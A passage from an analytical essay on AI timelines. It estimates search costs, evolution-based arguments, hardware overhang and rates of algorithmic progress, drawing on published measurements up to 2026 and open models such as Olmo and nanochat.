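steps, as *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) sets out.

Kurzweil's 2010 estimate for the brain's design was 25 megabytes, or 2 × 10⁸ bits. For a program of that length, the limit is

2^(200,000,001) × t* ≈ 10^(60,000,000) × t*.

The AI chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 can do about 5 × 10²¹ operations a second, or 1.6 × 10³⁸ in a billion years. If running and checking a program took a single operation, an exhaustive search of that length could cover programs up to 126 bits long, about the length of 16 typed characters. If each candidate had to be raised like a child before it could be tested, at Cotra's figure of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit would be 46 bits, or fewer than six characters.

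Blind search gives forecasters no usable date, because doubling the computing power only lets the search reach programs one bit longer. If computing power doubled every year, blind search would take about 200 million years to reach programs of 200 million bits. Better estimates of the program's length would not help much. Even Worden's figure of 1.25 megabytes, the lowest of the genome-based estimates, gives a multiplier with three million digits.

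*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a method that can remove the multiplier by searching for proofs that a program is correct and fast, instead of trying out every program. But Hutter notes that this adds an even larger fixed amount of computation at the start.

### Searches that use feedback

How many tries a search takes depends heavily on whether a partly correct answer can be recognized as better than a wrong one. Suppose a lock has 200 million switches. If it opens only when every switch is right, a burglar may have to try 2^(200,000,000) settings. If it also clicks whenever a switch moves to the right position, 200 million tries are enough, even though the combination is just as long.

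Evolution gets this kind of feedback when a slightly better brain leaves more offspring. Training a neural network by gradient descent gets much more, because one calculation shows which way to adjust every connection at once. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, has about 60 million connection strengths. At 32 bits each, they take up 1.9 billion bits, almost ten times the 200 million bits in Kurzweil's 25 megabytes. Training found a good setting with about 10¹⁹ FLOP. The search was easier because many other settings would have worked as well.

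However, people chose the network's structure and training method, and gradient descent filled in what the network learned. To find a better learning method by gradient descent, developers need a score that improves gradually as the method gets better. Nobody knows whether such a score would keep improving gradually all the way to a human-level learner.

Human researchers also use what they already know, so only the length of the part they are missing matters to them. Suppose they had everything except k bits, could only guess those, and needed to run one artificial childhood of 10²⁴ FLOP to test each guess. Finding ten missing bits would take about 10²⁷ FLOP, and finding thirty would take about 10³³. This calculation would be useful for forecasting, but nobody knows k.

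Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, is optimistic about human guessing. Each unnecessary bit in the description of an answer doubles the time his search method takes, so the method works well only in a language that expresses good ideas very concisely. Human brains evolved for "jumping in trees", yet people prove deep theorems. Levin infers that the brain has an efficient and fairly universal way of guessing, and suggests that people's broad agreement about which ideas are neat is a sign of it. He admits this is only a feeling. The proofs he mentions also took many people a long time and built on centuries of earlier mathematics.

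Levin also recalls a case in which experts were wrong about how hard a problem was. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov challenged colleagues at his seminar over the common belief that the work needed to multiply two numbers must grow with the square of their number of digits. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster method, and later methods made the work nearly proportional to the number of digits. The work required by the best known method is therefore weak evidence of how much the best possible method would require, both for finding a mind's program and for running it.

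### What evolution's success shows

Evolution produced minds without understanding them, and the philosopher David Chalmers and Moravec both argue from this that people can probably build one before long. Moravec compared the problem to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of the argument. In one, evolution's success shows that the problem is not extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method of their own. In the other, engineers repeat evolution on a computer.

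Shulman and Bostrom estimated what the second version would take. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at a time. At a fruit fly's 10⁵ neurons each, they have 10²⁴ neurons, and a further factor of ten allows for all other animals. To run a billion years of this in one year, a computer would need 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the model neurons are. The low end appears to be a slip. Their simplest model takes about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives

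10²⁵ neurons × 1 FLOP/s × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ FLOP/s.

A computer running at 10³⁴ FLOP/s for a year would perform 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, close to Cotra's evolution anchor. At the rate of hardware progress they assumed, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, a supercomputer would reach that speed more than a century after El Capitan.

Engineers could need far less computation than evolution used. Much of natural selection acted on immune systems and other traits unrelated to intelligence, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom thought the reduction might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and saw no way to tell which. That range is too wide for the second version to give a date, so the argument depends mostly on the first.

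Both versions of the argument also face what Shulman and Bostrom call an observation selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, everyone who wondered how often it evolves would live on a planet where it had. They would observe the same thing if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. How far this effect weakens the argument depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from one's own existence.

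They illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. Heads creates ten people and tails creates a thousand, each in a numbered room, and one person finds that their room number is ten or lower. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random member of everyone who exists. Everyone created by heads has a number that low, but only 1 per cent of those created by tails do, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that people should favour theories on which more observers exist. This makes tails a hundred times more likely before the room number is considered, which cancels the evidence from the number and makes heads and tails equally likely.

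SIA overwhelmingly favors the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because far more observers would exist if it did. Someone who accepts SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve, even if the other evidence is a trillion trillion to one against that. Many people will see this as a reason to doubt SIA. SIA also implies that if there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, then it certainly does.

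Under SSA, the mere fact that humans evolved is not evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, but other facts about evolution still count. Observers have to find that intelligence evolved once in their own ancestry, but not that complex brains evolved several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses developed memory and tool use separately. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

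This is good evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal does not take extraordinary luck. Evolving the nervous system that these animals share may still have taken luck, since it happened only once. It is also uncertain how much luck it takes to get from a crow's intelligence to a scientist's, because only humans have done it, though they may have kept other animals from doing so by occupying the niche first.

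The timing of evolution provides more evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter noted that intelligence took about 4 billion years to appear on a planet that would be habitable for perhaps 5.5 billion. He saw no reason for the time evolution typically takes to produce intelligence to match the lifetime of a star. If that time were much shorter, people should have appeared much earlier, so he concluded that it is probably much longer and that intelligence is rare.

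But the same timing limits how many lucky steps there were. Shulman and Bostrom quote the economist Robin Hanson's comparison with picking locks. A burglar has one hour to open five locks, which take between 36 seconds and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about successes. In one such success, the three hardest locks took 15, 17 and 19 minutes. Among successes, the hard steps take about the same time as one another, and about that much time is usually left over at the end. If evolution needed n hard steps, the share of successful planets on which intelligence appeared as early as it did on Earth is about

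(4.5 / 5.6)ⁿ,

with time in billions of years and about 1.1 billion still to come. For seven steps this is roughly a fifth, and for a hundred it is about 3 in 10 billion. Evolution therefore can't have depended on hundreds of separate strokes of luck, and at most one is likely in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged.

The method can't show how hard each step was, because an extremely hard step would look the same among the successes as a less hard one. Some of the steps, such as the origin of life, may also be irrelevant to AI because engineers don't need to repeat them. The evidence moderately supports the idea that a feasible search can find intelligence once it has something like neurons to work with. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to complete that search, and nobody knows how much faster people will be.

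### Designs too compact to think of

Evolution's designs might be hard for people to devise because they are so short. Copying errors favour short genomes. If each letter has a chance μ of being miscopied and a parent has T offspring, at least one perfect copy survives on average only if the genome has fewer than about ln T / μ letters. With ten offspring and an error rate of 1 per cent, the limit is about 230 letters. Sexual reproduction loosens this limit, but long genomes are still a disadvantage, so evolution favours mechanisms that do several jobs.

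The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* shows how a simple mechanism can be hard to find. An engineer who wanted a microscopic robot to move towards oxygen would probably give it sensors, a way of comparing their readings, and propellers. The bacterium instead twists as it grows. When food is short, the cells form long chains that tangle together, and because the tangled ends can't turn, the twisting pushes loops of cells outwards. Cells with more oxygen grow faster, so most of the loops form on the side where the oxygen is. The colony moves towards oxygen without measuring which direction the oxygen is in. If the brain learns by mechanisms like this, researchers might study the brain for decades without recognising them, and might never invent them independently.

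Engineers don't have to match this compactness. The shooting game *.kkrieger* fits its levels, textures, enemies and music into less than 100 kilobytes by generating almost everything from rules. An ordinary version might take a gigabyte but would be much easier to write. Each kidney grows about a million tiny filters from a compact genetic design, while engineers build artificial kidneys from separately designed parts. A program for a mind could also be a thousand times longer than the genome and still work. The genome shows that a short program exists, but the first program people find may well be long.

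This addresses the worry about compactness better than the worry about missing ideas. Programmers can replace a clever trick with a lot of ordinary code only if they know what the trick achieves. Otherwise they have to get the program's extra length from training, which takes computing power.

### When the program comes last

If the program arrives after the hardware, T = max(H, S) equals S. Forecasters can use hardware trends to find the earliest possible date for a program of a given efficiency, but not how much later the program will arrive. For any assumed delay, they can calculate how much surplus hardware will have built up. If computing power per dollar kept growing by 49 per cent a year, a dollar would buy 54 times as much computing power ten years after the hardware became affordable, and about 2,900 times as much after twenty years. Anna Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute,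 pointed out that a program arriving this late might run much faster than a human mind from the start.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) begins with the argument that hardware will match the brain within several decades and that the software will follow within two more, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Sandberg's blog post about their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), puts cheap human-level processors at about 2040 and allows thirty years for the software, which gives 2070 for an "intelligence explosion", a rapid increase in ability as AI systems improve AI. The ten-year difference comes from the longer delay assumed for software.

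They doubted that the software would follow so reliably. Sandberg wrote that computing power had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as dramatically. He suggested that progress in AI depended on rare ideas that have to come one after another. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't do what 1,000 people do in ten years.

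Shulman and Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would arrive gradually if it came early and suddenly if it came late. If the software is easy to develop, somebody will build the first human-level AI as soon as the largest computers can barely run it, and running more copies will require more hardware. If the software is hard to develop, hardware will be plentiful by the time somebody finds the program, and many copies can run at once. Sandberg found it hard to see how an arrival could be both late and gradual. He thought a sudden arrival would be dangerous, because societies would have little time to prepare and developers would be tempted to neglect safety. He suggested working on brain emulation to get human-level AI while hardware was still scarce, but noted that the neuroscience it requires could also be finished only after hardware was plentiful.

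The main objection to treating S as independent of hardware is that researchers use hardware to search. Sandberg himself listed chess, computer vision and the use of larger datasets among the areas in which better machines had helped. How much they help depends on how far computing can replace researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a formula from economics for two inputs that can only partly replace each other. If researchers and computing have equal weight, one version is

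pace = (½ L^(−0.2) + ½ C^(−0.2))^(−5),

where L is the amount of research labour and C the amount of computing, both as multiples of today's. Unlimited labour with today's computing would speed up research by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, close to the 30 that Forethought gives. By the same formula, ten times as much computing with the same researchers speeds it up 2.8-fold, so twenty years of work would take about seven. The exponent matters enormously. As −0.2 moves closer to zero, the ceiling of 32 rises without limit.

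If more hardware does speed up the search, the program arrives sooner and a hardware surplus has less time to build up. But a search that uses a lot of computing itself creates a surplus. Cotra's short-horizon anchor, for example, needs 10³¹ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run the trained program. A developer who did the training in one year would need 3 × 10²³ FLOP/s, and the same machines could then run about 30 million copies, if they had enough memory. So an early arrival could also be sudden. Shulman and Sandberg's gradual case assumes that the first program uses nearly all the hardware its developer can afford, but a trained program might use only a tiny fraction of it.

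## How far better software replaces hardware

The size of a hardware surplus depends on how much computing power the program needs, and programmers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. Researchers have measured how fast this happens, and forecasters can use their measurements to estimate how much extra hardware an older method would need to match a newer one.

### Holding the result fixed

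To measure algorithmic progress, a researcher picks a level of performance, finds how much computing it took to reach that level in an early year and in a later one, and divides the first amount by the second. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for image recognition. Their standard was the score of AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. As Astral Codex Ten quotes Cotra's account, they rebuilt six open-source networks published between 2012 and 2019 and trained each until it matched that score. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet had. Since

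log₂ 44 ≈ 5.5,

the requirement halved about five and a half times in 84 months, or once every 15 months. A curve through all six networks gives 16 months. Hardware that doubled in power every two years would have taken eleven years to supply the same factor of 44.

The result applies only to AlexNet's level of performance, which was easy to reach by 2019. Astral Codex Ten reports later research in which the apparent speed of progress varied about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. This helps explain why Cotra's forecast, based largely on the AlexNet study, underestimated the speed of progress. Estimates also depend on the method. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to many image-recognition networks and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months. Over seven years, that would be a reduction by a factor of about 650, compared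 with 44 from retraining the networks.

### Old machines with new programs

Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covered older kinds of software, including programs for chess, Go and factoring large numbers. According to Cotra, Paul Christiano thought its results were consistent with the computing power needed for a given result halving every 13 to 36 months. A two-year doubling time for hardware falls in the middle of that range.

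The most direct comparison comes from programs that solve the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true and false values for its variables. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, so twenty years of progress in software helped about as much as the same period of progress in hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes this test along with several others.

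Better software has replaced hardware at least as well in chess. Michael Hippke calculated in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) that the modern program Stockfish, running on a 100-megahertz desktop computer from 1994, would play about as well as Deep Blue did in 1997. The desktop managed at most about 100 MIPS, while Moravec put Deep Blue at 3 million, which suggests a 30,000-fold gain from software. That figure overstates the gain, because Deep Blue relied on raw speed more than the best programs for ordinary computers did. Hippke put the gain over older programs in general at about a hundredfold, or ten years of hardware progress. Chess programs built on neural networks lost more of their strength on slow machines.

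Measurements of a single field can also differ widely. Cotra cites a finding that the time commercial software took to solve mixed-integer programs, which are widely used in planning and scheduling, halved every 13 months on fixed hardware from 1996 to 2017, a speedup of nearly 700,000 times. Koch and colleagues (2022) compared solvers from around 2001 with solvers from 2020 and found a 50-fold speedup from software and a 20-fold speedup from hardware. The periods and test problems differ, but part of the gap may come from problems the old solvers could not finish, for which nobody can calculate a speedup. Koch and colleagues considered the ability to solve those problems the most important advance.

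Sherry and Thompson (2021) studied more than 100 families of algorithms and found that 30 to 43 per cent had improved faster than hardware on problems with a million items, while many others had stagnated. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a program for human-level AI will become more efficient at the average rate for software.

### The rate for language models

Hernandez and Brown could retrain their networks because image classifiers were small. Ho and colleagues worked from published results instead, using models that researchers had tested on Wikipedia articles and on a collection of text called the Penn Treebank. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how a language model's errors shrink as it grows:

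L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues then supposed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year, so that a model from 2023 behaves like a larger model from 2012 trained on more text. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two gains multiply. If the effective number of parameters doubles every T_N months and the effective amount of data every T_D months, effective compute doubles every

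T_C = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)

months. For example, if each took 16.8 months to double on its own, effective compute would double every 8.4.

Ho and colleagues had the necessary data for 231 models, whose training compute spanned more than eight orders of magnitude. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out some of the data and predicting it from the rest. The preferred version gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, a doubling time of 8.4 months compounds to a gain of about 54,000-fold. At 14 months the gain is about 700-fold, and at 5 months it is nearly 90 million-fold. Even so, they found that growth in physical compute contributed more to the improvement in language models than growth in efficiency did.

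Astral Codex Ten's review of Cotra's forecast used an Epoch AI figure for software progress, a threefold gain in efficiency each year, which halves the computing power needed for a given result every 7.6 months. Computing power per dollar grows by 49 per cent a year, so one year of better methods gives a developer the same gain as 2.8 years of cheaper chips.

### Gains that appear only on large machines

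These calculations assume that a method saves the same proportion of compute on every machine. Ho and colleagues also tried versions of their formula in which methods changed how quickly a model improves with size, and those fitted the data almost as well. They therefore could not tell whether small and large developers got the same benefit.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this with small-scale experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from the LSTM, a type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The transformer, which can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones, replaced it as the standard after 2017. At the performance of a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations they tested together gave only a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, they put total algorithmic progress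 at perhaps 20-fold, less than hardware had improved over the period.

The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute. If the total gain kept rising by a factor of 2.5 for every tenfold increase in compute, as it does between those two figures, it would reach about 13,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP. This is a long extrapolation from two numbers, but it is within the range that Ho and colleagues' interval allows. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the gain at 2023 compute levels, measured in logarithms, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. In a total gain of 10,000-fold, the switch would account for a factor of about 760 and everything else for a factor of about 13. Most of the remainder came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

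This weakens the idea that software progress is independent of hardware. Researchers limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP could have invented the transformer and concluded that it was a modest improvement. Developers got the rest of its value by building much larger machines, so some of the progress attributed to software in the standard measurements depended on hardware progress. For the same reason, the measured trend gives little support to the claim that one graphics card may suffice for a human-level program. The trend also concerns training, and a method that reduces the computation needed for training does not necessarily reduce the computation needed to run the finished system.

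Extrapolating a steady trend is also riskier if most of the gain came from one change of architecture. The smooth halving every eight months would then be partly an effect of averaging, and the next large gain could come next year or in twenty years.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much better training text and better recipes for building models had each improved training efficiency. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or a halving of the compute needed every 13 months. That is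 slower than Epoch AI's rate, as expected at small scale, though using only published recipes may also have lowered the estimate. Most of the improvement came from developers getting better at collecting and filtering training text, rather than from changes to the learning program.

The table converts the measurements into a common exchange rate, using the recent 49 per cent annual gain in computing power per dollar.

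| Measurement | Halving time (months) | Gain per year | Years of cheaper chips worth one year of better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 16 | 1.7-fold | 1.3 |
| Image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu | 9 | 2.5-fold | 2.3 |
| Mixed-integer programming, 1996–2017 | 13 | 1.9-fold | 1.6 |
| Language models, Ho and colleagues | 8.4 | 2.7-fold | 2.5 |
| Language models, Epoch AI | 7.6 | 3-fold | 2.8 |
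| Small language models, Patel and Han | 13 | 1.9-fold | 1.6 |

Individual developers can do much better than the average. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading model with downloadable weights, using about 50 times fewer FLOP. The training cost about $500,000 and used roughly half the compute of GPT-3. At the recent rate of improvement in chip prices, it would take almost ten years to get the same saving from hardware.

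### Whether research runs out of computing

Scale-dependent gains also matter for the software intelligence explosion that some forecasters expect if AI systems take over AI research, in which progress accelerates without new hardware. In many models, the outcome depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort that produces it. Progress accelerates if r exceeds 1 and otherwise slows down. If growing hardware has inflated the measured efficiency gains, estimates of r are too high.

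Davidson (2026) thinks the error is small and illustrates this with an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company should train a model with the new methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If matching that model with the old methods would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is 2.5-fold. The growth rate implied by a 2.5-fold gain is about a quarter lower than that implied by a 3.3-fold gain.

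The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two measurements, and Davidson expects companies to measure their progress every few months. A study that covers a decade could need a much larger correction, since compute grew many thousandfold after researchers invented some of the methods it counts. Davidson stresses that his numbers are made up, and he asks AI companies to publish the real ones.

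A shortage of computing power for experiments could also hold research back, as Whitfill and colleagues assumed in their model. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers newer evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. He writes that AI had already added enough research labour to make progress about twice as fast, and that a shortage of computing power had not prevented this speedup.

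In the previous section's formula for labour and computing, an exponent of −0.2 caps the speed-up at 32, and about 4.5 times as much labour is enough to double the pace. An exponent of −1 caps the speed-up at 2, so no finite amount of extra labour could quite double the pace on fixed hardware. A real doubling is therefore strong evidence against the most pessimistic versions of the formula. But laboratories were also buying more chips at the time, so this test did not isolate the effect of labour, and a limit of 32 would hardly have been noticeable yet. Davidson still finds it plausible that computing will become a bottleneck later.

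### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Language models have two main training stages. In pretraining they learn to predict text, and in post-training they learn to answer questions, reason and carry out tasks, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that developers use pretraining loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. He regards pretraining as training a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits.

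The loss, or log-perplexity, is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.99), or 37 per cent, for the right token, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47 per cent.

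OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), working for METR, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one at the later rate. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

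A scaling law like the one Ho and colleagues used does not predict this. If effective compute grows by the same factor each year, the avoidable part of the loss shrinks by about the same percentage each year, so each year's fall should be smaller than the last. Unless the measurement is misleading, effective compute must have grown much faster in 2026.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) gives some reasons to doubt the chart. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The test sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. However, the 2024 token change would not by itself produce a bend in 2026.

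Another explanation for the steep fall is that OpenAI was catching up. GPT-5.2's loss differed little from that of GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier. The forum commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once to hardware that had accumulated in the meantime. If so, the fall came from using up a hardware surplus and need not continue.

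Anthropic's data fit this explanation fairly well. Kaplan (2026), its chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels are not comparable. But if Anthropic had no such flat period and its loss still began to fall somewhat faster, catching up probably explains much of the bend but not all of it.

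The record can't settle how much of the improvement came from methods. Suppose, for illustration, that loss falls as the twentieth root of effective compute. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 then takes

(0.91 / 0.76)²⁰ ≈ 37

times as much effective compute. OpenAI could have got there with 37 times the machines and no better methods, or with about six times as much of each. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training FLOP, which is the information a forecaster needs to tell these apart.

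Loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Two broad indexes of AI ability, Epoch AI's and METR's, don't show the bend that appears in OpenAI's losses in early 2026. METR researchers suggested in December that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. Improving this can raise test scores with little change in loss, and OpenAI may have relied more on it before 2026. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their ability scores as 127 and 149 and credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

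Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of this effect for reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among those with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52 per cent as fast as they did among the best of these models at any loss, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If this holds for other models, the pretraining measurements in the table miss about half of recent progress, and better software replaces more hardware than they imply.

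### Minimum running times that turned out to be wrong

Every measurement so far compares one known method with another, so none shows how little computing the best possible method would use. Computer scientists have tried to establish such minimums for standard problems, but many of their results depend on unproved assumptions, and in October 2026 AI systems helped overturn several of the most important.

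The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis said that every method needs at least about 2^(δn) steps, for some fixed δ above zero, so a better algorithm could reduce the exponent only by a constant factor. OpenAI's AI disproved this with a computer-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also disproves it, with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

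A minimum that experts had relied on for more than two decades was therefore wrong. Forecasters should be at least as careful about claims that a mind needs at least a certain amount of computing, since nobody has stated the mind's task precisely enough to prove a minimum.

But the result does not mean 3-SAT is now easy in practice. For instance, a method with an exponent of 100n / log₂ n would also disprove the hypothesis, yet it would beat one with an exponent of n/3 only on formulas with more than 2³⁰⁰ variables.

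The other October results show how small a theoretical breakthrough can be. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened a proof by an Anthropic model that lowers it to 1.9992. For a billion numbers, this reduces the work by

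1 − (10⁹)^(−0.0008) ≈ 1.6 per cent,

even if each step of the new method is as cheap as a step of the old one. Their method for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995, which saves about 0.7 per cent for a million points. To halve the work on 3SUM, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

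## What language models show about program length and computing power

Nobody can specify a mind's task exactly, so the most direct evidence about its program comes from machines that already do some of what a mind does. Language models are the best of these machines, and a few developers have published almost everything they used to build theirs.

### One open model in detail

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research laboratory in Seattle. They released the training text, the code and many intermediate versions along with the finished weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The larger model has 32 billion weights. It trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on two runs of 100 billion tokens chosen to improve its mathematics, code and general knowledge, and finally on 100 billion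 tokens that included many long documents. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, this took

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (5.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The hardware records lead to a similar estimate. Each graphics processor processed 1,960 tokens a second, or about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The main stage used 512 processors for nine and a half days and 1,024 for another 35. At that rate they could have performed 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but crashes and other engineering problems took up some of the time. The whole project took about 56 days and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour.

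Developers can divide the same amount of computing differently between model size and training text. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the six-operations rule to other open models and gets 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen3-8B, which has a quarter as many weights as Olmo and was trained on six times as much text.

At 16 bits each, Olmo's weights fill 64 gigabytes, or 5 × 10¹¹ bits. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) allows four bytes per token for the training text, which makes 23 terabytes. This overstates the information in the text, because 17 bits are enough to pick out one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000, and English is predictable. At one bit per letter and about four letters per token, the text carries roughly 2 × 10¹³ bits, about 45 times what the weights can hold, so Olmo cannot have memorised most of it.

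### How short the code can be

In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a complete language model in 200 lines of Python with no outside libraries. The program reads names from a list of 32,000, turns their letters into numbers, and runs them through a small transformer. It then calculates how each of its 4,192 weights affected the error, or loss, and adjusts them all. In about a minute on a laptop, the loss falls from 3.3, the level of random guessing among 27 symbols, to about 2.37, and the model begins to generate new names such as "kamon" and "karai".

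Karpathy writes that the file contains the full algorithm and that "Everything else is just efficiency." The efficiency matters a great deal. At about seven tokens per name, the 1,000 training steps take

6 × 4,192 × 7 × 1,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁸ FLOP,

or 3 million a second. At that speed the laptop would need about 12 billion years to do Olmo's training, which is close to the age of the universe.

Karpathy's earlier *nanochat*, from October 2025, is a better guide to the length of a usable system. Its roughly 8,000 lines (about 334,000 characters) cover the main stages of training and a web page for chatting. Eight rented processors can use it to train a model in four hours, at a cost of about $100. That model can hold a simple conversation, but it solved only 7.6 per cent of a standard set of school arithmetic problems. Olmo's 32-billion-weight model solved 80.6 per cent of the same set before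 any training as an assistant. Olmo uses the same kind of program, with better text and about 26,000 times as much computing.

Both programs need the Python language, and *nanochat* also uses PyTorch, a large library that calculates the adjustments and runs them quickly on graphics processors. Karpathy's 200-line program has its own code for calculating the adjustments, so PyTorch mostly adds speed. The text is harder to replace. Ettinger and colleagues began with 9 trillion tokens that they had already cleaned. They removed duplicates, used a separate neural network to turn academic PDFs into plain text, and ran experiments to decide how much to take from each source. For the later stages, they added examples of step-by-step reasoning written by other models, so Olmo was trained partly on their output.

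A tuned setting can add almost nothing to a program's length and still be expensive to find. Olmo's peak learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was 6 × 10⁻⁴. That takes only a few characters to write, but developers find such numbers by trial. At one later stage, the Olmo team tried four learning rates, each on 256 processors for 36 hours. At $2 per processor-hour, that would come to about $74,000 for one setting, although the runs also produced the weights that the team merged into the model it kept.

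Olmo's own code is longer than *nanochat* because it has to coordinate a thousand processors. Even if it had 100,000 lines of the same average length, it would take up 4 megabytes, 1/16,000 the size of the weights.

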